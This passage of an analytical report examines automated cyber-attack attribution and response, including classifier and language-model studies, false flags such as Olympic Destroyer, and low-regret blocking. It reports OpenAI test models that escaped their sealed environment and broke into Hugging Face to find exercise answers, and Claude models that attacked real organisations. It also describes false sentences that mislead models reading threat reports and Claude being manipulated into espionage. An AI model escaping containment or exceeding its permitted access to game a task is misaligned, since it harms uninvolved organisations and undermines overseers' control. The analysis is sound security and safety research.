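The system abstained on 92% to 94% of unseen-group files in all three tests. The tests differed in how many such files they included, which affected the results much as the rarity of attacks determines how many matches are false. A company cannot know in advance which row applies to it, because that depends on who attacks it. New groups appear, and many known ones have left too few files to train on.

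Allowing a classifier to abstain is still a large improvement, because a closed-set classifier would have named a group for all 1,000 files in the hardest test and could have been right about at most 130.

The results for known groups may also be somewhat inflated. Hackers often produce slightly different copies of the same program, so dividing a collection by file can put near-identical copies in both the training and test data. A file from a new campaign would be harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that large, well-labelled collections are scarce and that they tested only one method of extracting features.

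### The labels are judgements too

In all of these tests, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label in the collection. Analysts assigned those labels, mostly without a confession or court verdict to check them against. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) describes expert analysis as valuable for complex attacks but says it introduces subjectivity and possible bias. A classifier trained on the analysts' labels learns any such bias.

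When Williams and colleagues merged their two collections, they found 514 files in both, and 99% of these had matching labels. This agreement is good evidence against clerical errors but weaker evidence that the labels are true, because both collections may have taken them from the same public reports.

If analysts label 90% of files correctly and a classifier agrees with their labels 95% of the time, the classifier's true accuracy is between 85% and 95%. It is 85% if every disagreement is on a file the analysts labelled correctly, and 95% if every disagreement corrects one of their mistakes. Adding more files with the same kind of label would not narrow this range.

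Accuracy scores also depend on how the scoring treats alternative names for a group. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026), a study of language models that read threat reports, found that counting "Winnti Group" as wrong where the answer key had "APT41" lowered one model's measured precision on group names from 57% to 39%.

### Language models that propose a culprit

Language models can use evidence that a malware classifier ignores, such as the victims, the timing and the wording of phishing emails. *AURA* (Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a system of several models. An analyst enters traces of an attack, and the system searches 2,199 published threat reports for similar passages. One model checks whether the passages are relevant. If they are not, the system can rephrase the query and search the web. A final model compares the traces with what the passages report about known groups,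 then outputs the most likely group, a runner-up, the likely countries and an explanation.

Rani and Shukla tested AURA on 30 reports newer than their models' training data, with web search switched off so that it could not look up the answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the best at identifying the group responsible. Its first choice was right for 19 of the 30 reports (63%), and it named the right country for 26 (87%). The system had more than 150 groups to choose from, so 63% is far better than guessing.

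These figures are still a weak basis for automatic action. With only 30 cases, the true success rate for identifying groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 78%. Rani and Shukla also gave AURA three attempts at each report and counted a success if any one of them was right, whereas a live system would have to settle on one answer without knowing which attempt was right. The traces also came from finished reports, whose writers had already decided which evidence belonged together, and nobody will have done that work while an intrusion is under way.

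The score for countries is higher partly because a wrong group can still come from the right country. In the two misses that Rani and Shukla describe, AURA chose APT29 when the answer was APT28, and Kimsuky when the answer was the Lazarus Group. APT28 and APT29 are both linked to Russia, and Kimsuky and the Lazarus Group are both linked to North Korea. Such a mistake could send a defender looking for the wrong tools, but it would not by itself lead a government to blame the wrong state.

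AURA's explanations are harder to evaluate. Rani and Shukla used GPT-4o to grade them, and the average scores were 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 7.0 for clarity, but none of the criteria covered whether the attribution was correct. When AURA wrongly chose Kimsuky, its explanation cited South Korean targets and web addresses imitating Naver, a popular South Korean service, and was as persuasive as a correct one would be. AURA gives no confidence score, though Rani and Shukla list adding one as a possible improvement.

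### Consistency and confidence

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested whether large language models give the same answer twice and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. The tests used 350 real reports on 86 groups. Earlier studies had reported precision of up to 89% on passages of roughly 20 to 100 words, but these reports averaged about 3,000 words. The three models tested, all from 2024, extracted the right group in 87% to 89% of the reports, although the group's name was usually in the text.

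The models did worse when they had to supply the country. Given a group's name and description, they named the wrong country for 22% to 30% of groups. Adding worked examples to the instructions, which often helps language models, lowered one model's success rate from 78% to 64%.

The models' scores varied little between runs compared with their error rates. Mezzi and colleagues gave the models identical instructions ten times and calculated a range for each score. The widest range was two percentage points for extracting facts from reports and six for supplying facts about groups. However, individual answers can change from one run to the next even when the average score is stable.

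Mezzi and colleagues' findings on confidence matter more for automation, because a system that acts alone needs a confidence threshold for acting. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The researchers measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in GPT-4o. For countries, the gap was 19 percentage points, and it doubled to 38 when the model was given worked examples. A rule such as "act above 90% confidence" would therefore not produce the error rate its author expected.

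Newer models are better at attribution, but how much better depends heavily on the test. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on two sets of attribution questions. When they applied the same scoring rules to both sets, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named the right group in 70% of cases on one set and 30% on the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82% and 42%.

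The easier set has only 50 questions, which use published descriptions of attacks with the group's name blanked out. Some of the originals may have been in a model's training data, in which case the test partly measures memory. The set's original scoring is also more generous because it gives credit for naming a related group, and under that rule the two models scored 86% and 94%. Published tests can therefore give scores as different as 42% and 94% for the same model, so a vendor or a critic could quote whichever suits them.

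Models have also done poorly on tests closer to analysts' daily work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) uses material from a working threat intelligence operation and asks models to explain who was behind an incident and what caused it. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the models sorted incoming reports adequately, but none met analysts' standards on complex attribution. The survey mentions GPT-4-class models, so the result may understate what the latest models can do.

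Qian's October 2026 study tests a much more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, and two cheaper ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. It uses the same collection of reports as Mezzi and colleagues, but scores every name a model extracts instead of only its main answer. The two cheaper models found at least 96% of the correct groups in the test reports, but only 28% to 34% of the group names they produced were in the answer key. GPT-6.1-Sol did no better overall on groups than DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

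Across groups, software flaws and attack techniques together, about 66% of the models' wrong answers were things the report mentioned only as background. For example, a model might name as the attacker a group that the report's author had brought up for comparison. Another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, so the precision figures understate the models' precision. Only about 1% had no support in the text.

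Their stated confidence was of little use. The cheaper models typically put it at 80 to 90 out of 100 or higher, but only 5% to 32% of their answers were right, depending on the type of fact. GPT-6.1-Sol was also badly overconfident. The problem extends beyond security. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models are overconfident on average and most of all on difficult questions, and attribution is difficult. Choosing the most accurate model does not solve the problem either, because the most accurate of the 15 leading models in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) was not the best calibrated.

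An alternative is to ask the same question several times and trust the answers that recur. Qian found that among the 30% of group names that DeepSeek's model repeated most consistently, half were right, compared with 32% overall. But in one such ranking, 11 of the top 13 names were wrong, so a rule that acted only on the most consistent answers would have started with mostly wrong names.

Qian then added one sentence to each of 45 reports, falsely attributing the attack to an unrelated organisation. DeepSeek's model named the false culprit in 73% of cases and GLM's in 96%, generally with high confidence. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol, which may be less easily misled. The test is also a little unfair, because a person asked only to extract a report's claims might copy the false one too. An analyst investigating the attack would check where the claim came from. A system that turns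 reports directly into blocking rules or accusations skips that check, so anyone who can insert a sentence into its sources can influence its attributions.

Researchers have mostly tested models on reading reports, which is different from, and in some ways easier than, investigating an intrusion from raw logs and malware. These results don't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would fail at such an investigation if they had enough time. So far, little direct evidence supports letting a model's attribution trigger an action without review. There is a much better case for using a model to suggest suspects to an analyst, since AURA's first two choices included the right group for 73% of the reports.

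### From a hostile connection to a state

Attributing an intrusion to a state requires showing that the activity was hostile, that a particular group carried it out, and that the group works for that state. Even a good classifier or language model supplies only one of these steps. Each step can be wrong, so the full attribution is less likely to be correct than any single step.

Suppose the software is 95% sure that the activity on the billing computer is hostile. If it is hostile, there is an 80% chance that the software has named the right group. If the group is right, there is a 90% chance that it serves the state in question. Then:

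0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684

The attribution to the state has about a 68% chance of being correct, which is lower than any of the three figures used to calculate it. The calculation does not require the three steps to be independent, because each figure is the probability that a step is correct given that the previous step was correct. The remaining 32% divides as follows.

| What may have happened | Probability | Was isolating the computer right? |
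|---|---|---|
| The activity was harmless | 5% | No |
| It was hostile, but the software named the wrong group | 19% | Yes |
| The group is right, but it does not serve the state | 7.6% | Yes |
| The group is right and it serves the state | 68.4% | Yes |

Isolating the computer was the right response in 95% of cases, but blaming the state on the same evidence could be wrong almost a third of the time. If an alert shows "95%" beside a group's name and a country's flag, readers may assume the figure also applies to the group and the country.

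The figure of 68% is slightly too low, because a wrong group may serve the same state, as in AURA's two misses. If half of the wrong groups did, the probability would rise to about 78%. It would fall if the calculation included the chance that the state did not order this particular attack, or that somebody copied the group's methods, as AI agents do in *Synthetic APTs* (2026). How sure a government must be before it responds is partly a legal question, but a demanding standard is hard to meet when attribution depends on three uncertain steps. For the state to be identified with 95% certainty, each step would need a probability of about 98.3%.

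Developers who test each tool separately can easily overlook that the tools' success rates multiply. Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, studied this problem in software that finds and repairs flaws in code. By their formula, if one program detects 80% of the flaws and another repairs 90% of those it receives, together they repair 72%. Someone who saw only the second program's results would expect 90%. The oversight can be worse in attribution, because a program that looks up a group's country in a table in effect treats the link between the group and the country as certain.

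The software judges afresh whether each connection is hostile and which group is responsible, so some of its mistakes will differ from case to case, but the last link, from group to government, is a single judgement that every case reuses. If analysts have assigned a group to the wrong state, every intrusion that the software correctly attributes to that group will be blamed on the wrong state, and the growing number of cases may be mistaken for stronger evidence. A program can keep the three probabilities separate, so that a containment rule uses the 95% and an official considering an accusation sees the 68%, along with the date and source of the judgement that ties the group to the state.

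## False flags, imitation and attacks that no state ordered

The error rates measured so far come from cases in which nobody was trying to cause an error, such as when a Yahoo server ends up on a list or two groups happen to use similar code. But hackers who know which traces lead analysts to a particular suspect can leave those traces on purpose. An operation built to look like someone else's work is called a false flag. Software's past accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will handle one.

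An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an unusual marking appears in 90% of the Lazarus Group's malicious files and, by coincidence, in one in 10,000 files from everyone else. Before checking for the marking, investigators think there is a 20% chance that Lazarus, which analysts link to North Korea, carried out an attack. If they find it, the probability becomes:

(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.96%

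The probability falls to about 82% if other hackers forge the marking in one attack in 20, and to 53% if they forge it in one in five. At these rates, the probability depends mainly on how often hackers forge the marking, and hardly at all on how rarely it appears by coincidence. Nobody can work out the forgery rate from a collection of old files, because any successful forgeries are filed under the wrong name. A second marking would not help much, because a forger who copied one may well have copied both.

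### Olympic Destroyer, February 2018

On February 9, 2018, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony. The official website reportedly went down, so people could not print tickets, and Wi-Fi failed for reporters on site. Within days, teams around the world had found features that pointed to China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in the case collection of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated centre.

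Talos reviewed the possible culprits later that month. The malware looked for a file with almost the same name as one used in a Lazarus bank robbery, and it wiped large files in the same unusual way as Lazarus malware. About 18.5% of its code matched a password-stealing tool of APT3, and one function had previously appeared only in the malware of APT10. Both groups have links to China. The malware also spread much like NotPetya, malware that caused huge losses worldwide in 2017.

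Talos found most of these clues weak because someone else could have produced them. Other researchers had already published the Lazarus file names and wiping routine, so anyone could have copied them, and APT3's tool was itself based on a free program. Talos did not attribute the attack to anyone, and neither had Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) on February 14, five days after the attack. Recorded Future also suggested that such an odd mixture of clues might itself be a sign of a false flag.

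The best forgery in Olympic Destroyer was harder to find because it was in the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in each program they build. The record lists the tools used. The one in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware, and according to SecurityWeek, the security company Kaspersky found it in no other file in its database. Software that scores similarity would have counted the two headers as a perfect match.

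Kaspersky's researchers noticed the match on February 13 and distrusted it because it was so good. On Securelist, the company's research site, they describe comparing the record with the program itself. The record listed a version of Microsoft's tools from the 1990s, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the record from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found a copy of the malware that had a genuine record and was apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the area's hotels. The hackers were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge it. ITWeb's *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018) reported Kaspersky's findings on March 9, so exposing the false flag took about four weeks.

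Finding the real culprit took much longer. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left open who was responsible, though it noted that the hackers had used some of the same commercial services as Sofacy, another name for APT28. In October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, the American and British governments named Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. APT28 is a different GRU unit, so Kaspersky's hint had pointed to the right service but the wrong unit. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) puts the probability that Unit 74455 was responsible at 95% or more and says the unit had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment of six officers, which is an accusation, not a verdict.

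The people running the Games' computers could not wait that long and did not need to. The British government says administrators prevented worse disruption by isolating the malware and replacing damaged machines.

A program could easily repeat Kaspersky's comparison of the record with the code, probably faster than a person, but someone has to think of the check first. Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told SecurityWeek that, as far as the company knew, nobody had used this kind of evidence for attribution before, and that the attackers had bet on somebody finding it. Automated checks are good at catching forgeries similar to earlier ones, but are less likely to catch one that fakes a kind of evidence nobody has yet thought to question.

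Talos also pointed out that when a security company or newspaper publicly blames the wrong group, the real culprit can cite the mistake in its own denials.

### Turla and the Iranian hackers' infrastructure

A mismatch between the forged record and the rest of the file exposed the forgery. Turla, a group that British officials suspect is based in Russia, used another group's real tools and servers, so its traces contained no such mismatch.

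In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published warnings about two pieces of malware, Neuron and Nautilus, that Turla was using alongside its own toolkit, Snake. Almost two years later, NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), written with support from the US National Security Agency, gave a different account of their origin, reporting that both were very likely Iranian. Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' systems and copied their files, including lists of current victims, passwords for their servers and the code needed to build the malware. The Iranians almost certainly did not know about it. A summary by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), cites the security company Symantec's identification of the Iranian group as APT34, also known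 as OilRig.

Turla first tried the malware on victims it had already hacked, then used it on new ones, mostly in the Middle East, where both groups were spying. It also used the Iranians' control servers to send its own tools to their victims.

The investigators worked this out by comparing many victims. On some machines, the malware had been installed from an address linked to Iranian hackers and later accessed from a server linked to Turla. They also recovered a log from a machine Turla controlled, which showed the group checking more than 3,500 addresses for Iranian back doors. If Turla had been working with the Iranians, it would presumably have known where the back doors were. The NCSC published its correction 23 months after its first warning and four months after Symantec described one of the cases.

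This may not have been a false flag. NCSC says Turla was pursuing its own intelligence goals and does not say that Turla wanted Iran to be blamed. Either way, a company that received Turla's malware through an Iranian server would have seen a connection to an address that really belonged to Iranian hackers. The company would have been wrong to conclude that Iran was attacking it, even if every label in its threat feed was correct.

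The case is also a problem for classifiers trained on old labels. A program trained in 2018 to treat Neuron as a sign of Turla would have attributed Iranian intrusions to Russia. If its developers had changed the label to Iran after NCSC's correction, it would have attributed some of Turla's intrusions to Iran. With Neuron as the only evidence, the program could at best list both groups without choosing between them. Telling them apart requires data on who connected to each victim and when, which one company cannot get from its own network.

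### Five imitations by one AI model

The GRU needed detailed knowledge of Microsoft's file formats to imitate Lazarus, and Turla had to break into other hackers' systems. *Synthetic APTs* (June 2026) tested whether AI makes imitation easier. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, play each of five groups, based on their public profiles in MITRE's catalogue. Three are linked to Russia, one to China and one to North Korea.

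Each character attacked two test networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a hospital and a government agency in a military exercise. An AI agent defended each network and had 30 minutes to prepare. Each character faced two different defending models on each network, making 20 runs in total. All 10 runs on the company network ended with the attacker controlling between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, which had much stricter barriers between its parts, the defenders won or drew all 10 runs, although in one the attacker took two machines after the defender's session had ended. The layout of the network affected the outcome far more than which group the attacking model was playing.

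The researchers then compared the techniques they had observed on the company network with the group's public profile.

| Group the model was playing | Techniques observed | Of these, in the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% |

*Synthetic APTs* concludes that somebody could plausibly mistake these imitations for the real groups, and its subtitle includes the phrase "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution", but its evidence does not establish either claim. No analyst in the study tried to identify an attacker, so nobody knows whether the imitations would have fooled one. A share of 71% would be impressive if the same run had matched the other four profiles much less well, but the paper does not give those figures. Some overlap is certain because all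 five profiles include attacks on internet-facing applications and the use of PowerShell, a standard Windows tool. An attacker who used only these common techniques would partly match every group.

The imitations were also incomplete. Individual runs showed only 4% to 34% of the relevant profile's techniques that were possible on the test network. None of the characters got in through targeted phishing emails, although the one playing APT29 sent some on the military network. None used custom malware, encrypted its communications with a control server or covered its tracks. Those gaps, especially the lack of custom malware, would matter to an analyst using Trend Micro's grades. A better model might well close some of these gaps.

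The paper argues that AI agents can pass for a particular state's hackers, but also that they all behave alike, whoever they are supposed to be. All 20 runs started with the same few steps, and in 8 of the 10 company runs the attacker took over the defenders' own management software, which was not in any group's profile. Convincing imitation will lead analysts to name the wrong group, whereas careful analysts will name no one if all attackers look the same. Naming no one is a loss for diplomacy but much safer for anyone whose systems respond automatically.

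The study has other limitations. It used one attacking model, which also drafted the lists of techniques from the logs, and a person then checked those lists. A preliminary test with different agent software produced recognisable imitations of APT28 and APT29, but the researchers have not repeated it for the other three groups. Seven of the 11 authors work at Alias Robotics, a security company that developed the agent software and one of the defending models, though the paper declares no competing interests.

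Attribution also draws on evidence other than attackers' habits, and an intercepted order is no less reliable because a model can learn those habits from MITRE's website. The study's most useful finding for automation is that the runs were hardest to tell apart in their first stages, when an automatic system would be deciding what to do. Easier imitation also raises the rate of forgery. In the invented example, an increase in forgeries from one attack in 20 to one in five cut the probability that an attribution was correct from 82% to slightly above 50%.

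### How an attacker could make a defender block itself

Attackers can also use false traces to trigger an automated response. If a firewall blocks any address that behaves in a certain way, an outsider who can produce that behaviour has some control over what it blocks. The attacker would pick an address that the defender needs. At the invented power company, this could be an address that a cloud provider shares among thousands of customers, including the contractor who maintains the company's equipment. If hostile traffic arrives from that address, or a false report puts it on a threat feed, the firewall also cuts off the contractor, without the attacker having to break in. Afterwards the logs show a real match and a rule that worked as intended.

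A state label could make the trick more effective. Paine and colleagues noted that some organisations may block everything connected with a group they particularly fear. An attacker who wanted the widest possible block would therefore imitate that group. The attacker might also use the disruption as cover, since staff busy restoring services have less time to look for an intruder.

Automated responses can do serious damage even when nobody provokes them, as the defenders in *Synthetic APTs* showed. One tightened its remote login settings and locked itself out, and the attacker went on to control 10 machines. Another noticed its attacker within 21 minutes but caused five incidents itself by responding too aggressively. The defenders had been explicitly instructed to keep services running. *Synthetic APTs* blames improvised security scripts and recommends tested playbooks instead. Playbooks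 would prevent many accidents, but they help less against provocation, because an attacker who learns a fixed rule can predict what will trigger it. Limiting what a rule can affect protects better than keeping the rule secret.

### Attacks by AI agents that nobody ordered

Every case so far had a person behind it who wanted to break in. In July 2026 that stopped being a safe assumption.

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and within hours reconstructed what the intruder had done and which passwords it had reached. The company could not tell which model was behind the attack, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. Four days later, with no culprit identified,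 Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented attacks driven by an AI agent.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that the attack came from its own test of the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to solve exercises inside a sealed environment. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke in to get them.

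At first, even OpenAI did not know that it was responsible for the compromise of Hugging Face's systems. Its later technical report dates the compromise to July 11–13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until July 19, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. An automatic system that struck back within seconds would have acted days before the organisation responsible could have identified the source of the attack.

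The technical traces could easily have misled an investigator. The models had used passwords they found online to get into four accounts on other services, and relayed traffic through one of them. Tracing that traffic might have led to the account's owner, who was innocent, like the woman in Arkansas in Lin's example. The security company Vectra AI argues that the case was solved only because OpenAI came forward. That is probably right for an investigation based on Hugging Face's own logs, although the police might eventually have solved it with access to other companies' records.

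OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had accessed real systems at three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. The models had been instructed to break into fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

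An analyst looking for a motive would have struggled to explain the choice of victims. The model attacked one organisation because its website had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Another victim was a security company the model had never encountered. Its scanner picked up a malicious program that the model had published for its fictional target. Analysts normally treat the choice of victim as evidence, as Mandiant did with APT1. Here the same method could have produced a plausible but false explanation of why some government wanted a security company's passwords.

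Anthropic's three models also reacted differently when they encountered signs that the targets were real. The oldest carried on, another concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three cases. They involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but the industry runs so many tests that more such cases could still occur.

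These incidents show why investigators should ask whether any state ordered an attack before asking which one did. A government that traced the Hugging Face attack to its source would have found an American company. Even after correctly identifying the machines, the company and the country, it would have been wrong to accuse the United States of ordering the attack. A classifier that can only choose between known state groups would have been wrong whatever it chose. The 68% probability worked out earlier for the attribution to a state would fall to 65% if there were a one-in-20 chance that nobody had ordered the attack. That one-in-20 figure is a guess, and nobody yet has the data to make a better estimate.

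Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, asks investigators to find out whether somebody ordered an agent's harmful act, or whether it resulted from unexpected behaviour, a malfunction or a hijacking. But the victim's network holds little of the evidence, because whoever ran the agent has the instructions, the model's reasoning and the test settings. That person may also be hard to find. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where more than 1.5 million accounts belonged to about 17,000 people.

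States will probably notice that they can use this confusion to deny responsibility. A government whose hackers are caught could now say that an experimental agent had escaped from a laboratory, an excuse that is no longer absurd after July 2026. OpenAI supported its account with a detailed technical report and brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. A government that offered the same explanation but refused to show any records would be much less credible.

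## Automatic containment on the defender's own systems

A company can contain an intrusion without knowing who is behind it, as the administrators in Pyeongchang did. It is harder to decide whether software should be allowed to do this on its own. That depends on how soon the intruder will do harm and how much damage a mistaken response would do.

### How fast intruders move

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer to another on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with the fastest taking 27 seconds. In a later report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. An analyst who is asleep or has forty other alerts to read will not stop an intruder that fast.

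Criminals often divide the work of an attack, with one group breaking in and handing its access to another, which may install ransomware. Mandiant's best-known figure is the median time between break-in and hand-off. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that it fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly anyone does damage afterwards. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) reports that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations that year. CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell help against fast attacks, and their figures come from their own casework.

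Spies move much more slowly. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days between break-in and discovery for espionage, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Hackers using Brickstorm malware stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases. By then, a company that keeps logs for the standard 90 days has no record of how they got in. If a spy has been on the network for four months, responding in ten seconds instead of an hour gains very little.

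The best evidence that fast containment helps comes from criminal attacks, while a state-linked indicator usually points to espionage. A company cannot assume that the intruder is only spying, because the label may be wrong and some state hackers aim to destroy systems, as they did at the Olympics.

AI may also speed up espionage. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that the company judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company, then used it against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, making several requests per second at its peak, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Claude also made things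 up, including passwords that did not work.

Security researchers doubted much of this. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), they pointed to the low success rate and the hackers' reliance on common, freely available tools. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators, so other companies could neither search their own logs nor check the attribution to China. Doubts about what the models could do now look weak, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face eight months later without anyone asking them to. The doubt about attribution remains because outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it, and Anthropic has an interest in both its models' reputation and selling AI for defence.

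By autumn 2026, the evidence no longer came from only one company. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had seen no rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs in which language models carry out the stages of an intrusion. The most prominent is Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use.

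CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure companies. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Such incidents are fairly clearly increasing, but the size of the increase is unclear.

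The NCSC adds that these frameworks exploit no new kinds of weakness and are noisy, which makes them easy to detect. That helps the case for automation, because a noisy attack can set off several independent alarms, which makes a match trustworthy. But the agency warns that later frameworks may be stealthier.

### Blocking what nobody uses

The easiest containment to automate is a block that nobody will notice. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where Watson developed the idea of low-regret actions, turned it into a procedure for indicators. Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, sets it out in a paper written with funding from CISA. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

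1. The software filters the incoming indicators by the organisation's own rules, discarding probable false positives and anything that existing tools already block.
2. It compares the rest with an allow list of addresses, websites and files that the organisation needs. Anything on that list goes to an analyst.
3. It searches the organisation's records to see whether any person or program there has ever used the address, website or file.
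4. If nobody has, it blocks the indicator.
5. If somebody has, it checks logs, reputation services and company policy. It blocks what passes those checks and sends the rest to an analyst.
6. It records every block and keeps a ready way to undo it.

The third step matters most. Frick begins with a search of the organisation's own records, which settles most cases. Companies often begin instead by asking outside services how dangerous an address is, which uses bandwidth and paid licences.

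That search also makes attribution unnecessary. The software checks what the organisation would lose by blocking the address, which does not depend on whether the address belongs to Russian intelligence, a criminal or a legitimate business. If the list is wrong, the organisation has blocked a harmless address that it was not using.

At the invented power company, the software would have blocked the suspicious address on the day the list arrived, if nobody there had used it before. Three weeks later, the firewall would have blocked the billing computer's connection. Staff would still want to know why the computer had tried to connect, but they would have more time to find out. At Burlington Electric, the Yahoo address would probably have failed the third step because employees use Yahoo email, so an analyst would have looked at it before the software could block it.

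In a pilot, the laboratory found that up to 99% of incoming indicators that were not false positives met the test in the third step. This means that almost nobody had used the listed addresses and files. It is not an accuracy rate, because it would be just as high for a random list of obscure, harmless websites.

The words "up to" also matter because a small drop in the share of indicators blocked automatically can greatly increase analysts' workload. Suppose 10,000 indicators a day pass the filter and an analyst needs five minutes for each one. Reviewing them all would take 833 hours. If 99% qualify for automatic blocking, reviewing the other 100 would take a little over eight hours, or about one person's shift. At 90%, analysts would have 1,000 left to review, which would take 83 hours, or more than ten shifts.

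Small risks also add up when software blocks thousands of addresses a day. If it blocks 9,900 a day and removes each block after 30 days, 297,000 blocks are in force at any time. Even if only one in 100,000 disrupts someone's work on a given day, staff will encounter about three wrong blocks daily. An address that no one on staff has used yet may belong to next month's supplier, or to a hosting company that puts many websites on one machine.

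The laboratory was stricter when it scored indicators centrally for many organisations, without access to each one's history. An address counted as low-regret only if it was on a block list and no more than two domain names pointed to it, unless it came from a source that analysts trusted highly. A domain name counted if somebody had registered it in the previous 30 days. About a third of all incoming intelligence passed. This figure and the 99% can both be correct because they come from different tests on different sets of indicators.

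Frick reports that organisations used analysts' time more efficiently by reviewing how the automation performed than by checking every indicator in advance. The paper gives no numbers to support this. It also doesn't report how many blocks staff later had to undo, which would be the most direct measure of regret.

The method is also much better at keeping intruders out than at removing those already inside. If a spy's malware has been contacting an address for months, the organisation's records will show that the address is in use, so the indicator will not qualify for the quick block.

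### Software that isolates computers and disables accounts

Removing an intruder usually means acting on something people use. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption does this without prior approval when its combined signals point to an attack in progress, such as ransomware spreading or somebody reading mail from a hijacked account. It can make the other protected computers on the network refuse traffic from a suspect machine, or disable a user's account.

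Customers can exempt particular accounts, groups of devices and addresses. If the suspect machine is one the whole company depends on, such as the server that checks everybody's passwords, Microsoft's software can block certain kinds of traffic and leave the rest running. That reduces the damage from a mistake but also lets a real intruder do more.

The precision figure of 99% or higher comes only from Microsoft, which sells the product and also evaluates it. For a customer whose software isolates or disables 50 machines and accounts a year, 99% precision would mean one mistake every two years, which most companies would accept. But the figure gives the same weight to wrongly isolating an intern's laptop as to wrongly disabling the account that runs a hospital's pharmacy system.

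Darktrace, a British security company, instead sells software that learns how each device normally behaves and reacts to departures from that pattern. The mildest response blocks one unusual connection. A stronger one restricts the device to its usual activity, so that a billing computer can still send bills but cannot start copying files to an unfamiliar server. Customers can require a person to confirm each action, allow the software to act alone only at night and at weekends, or exempt devices entirely.

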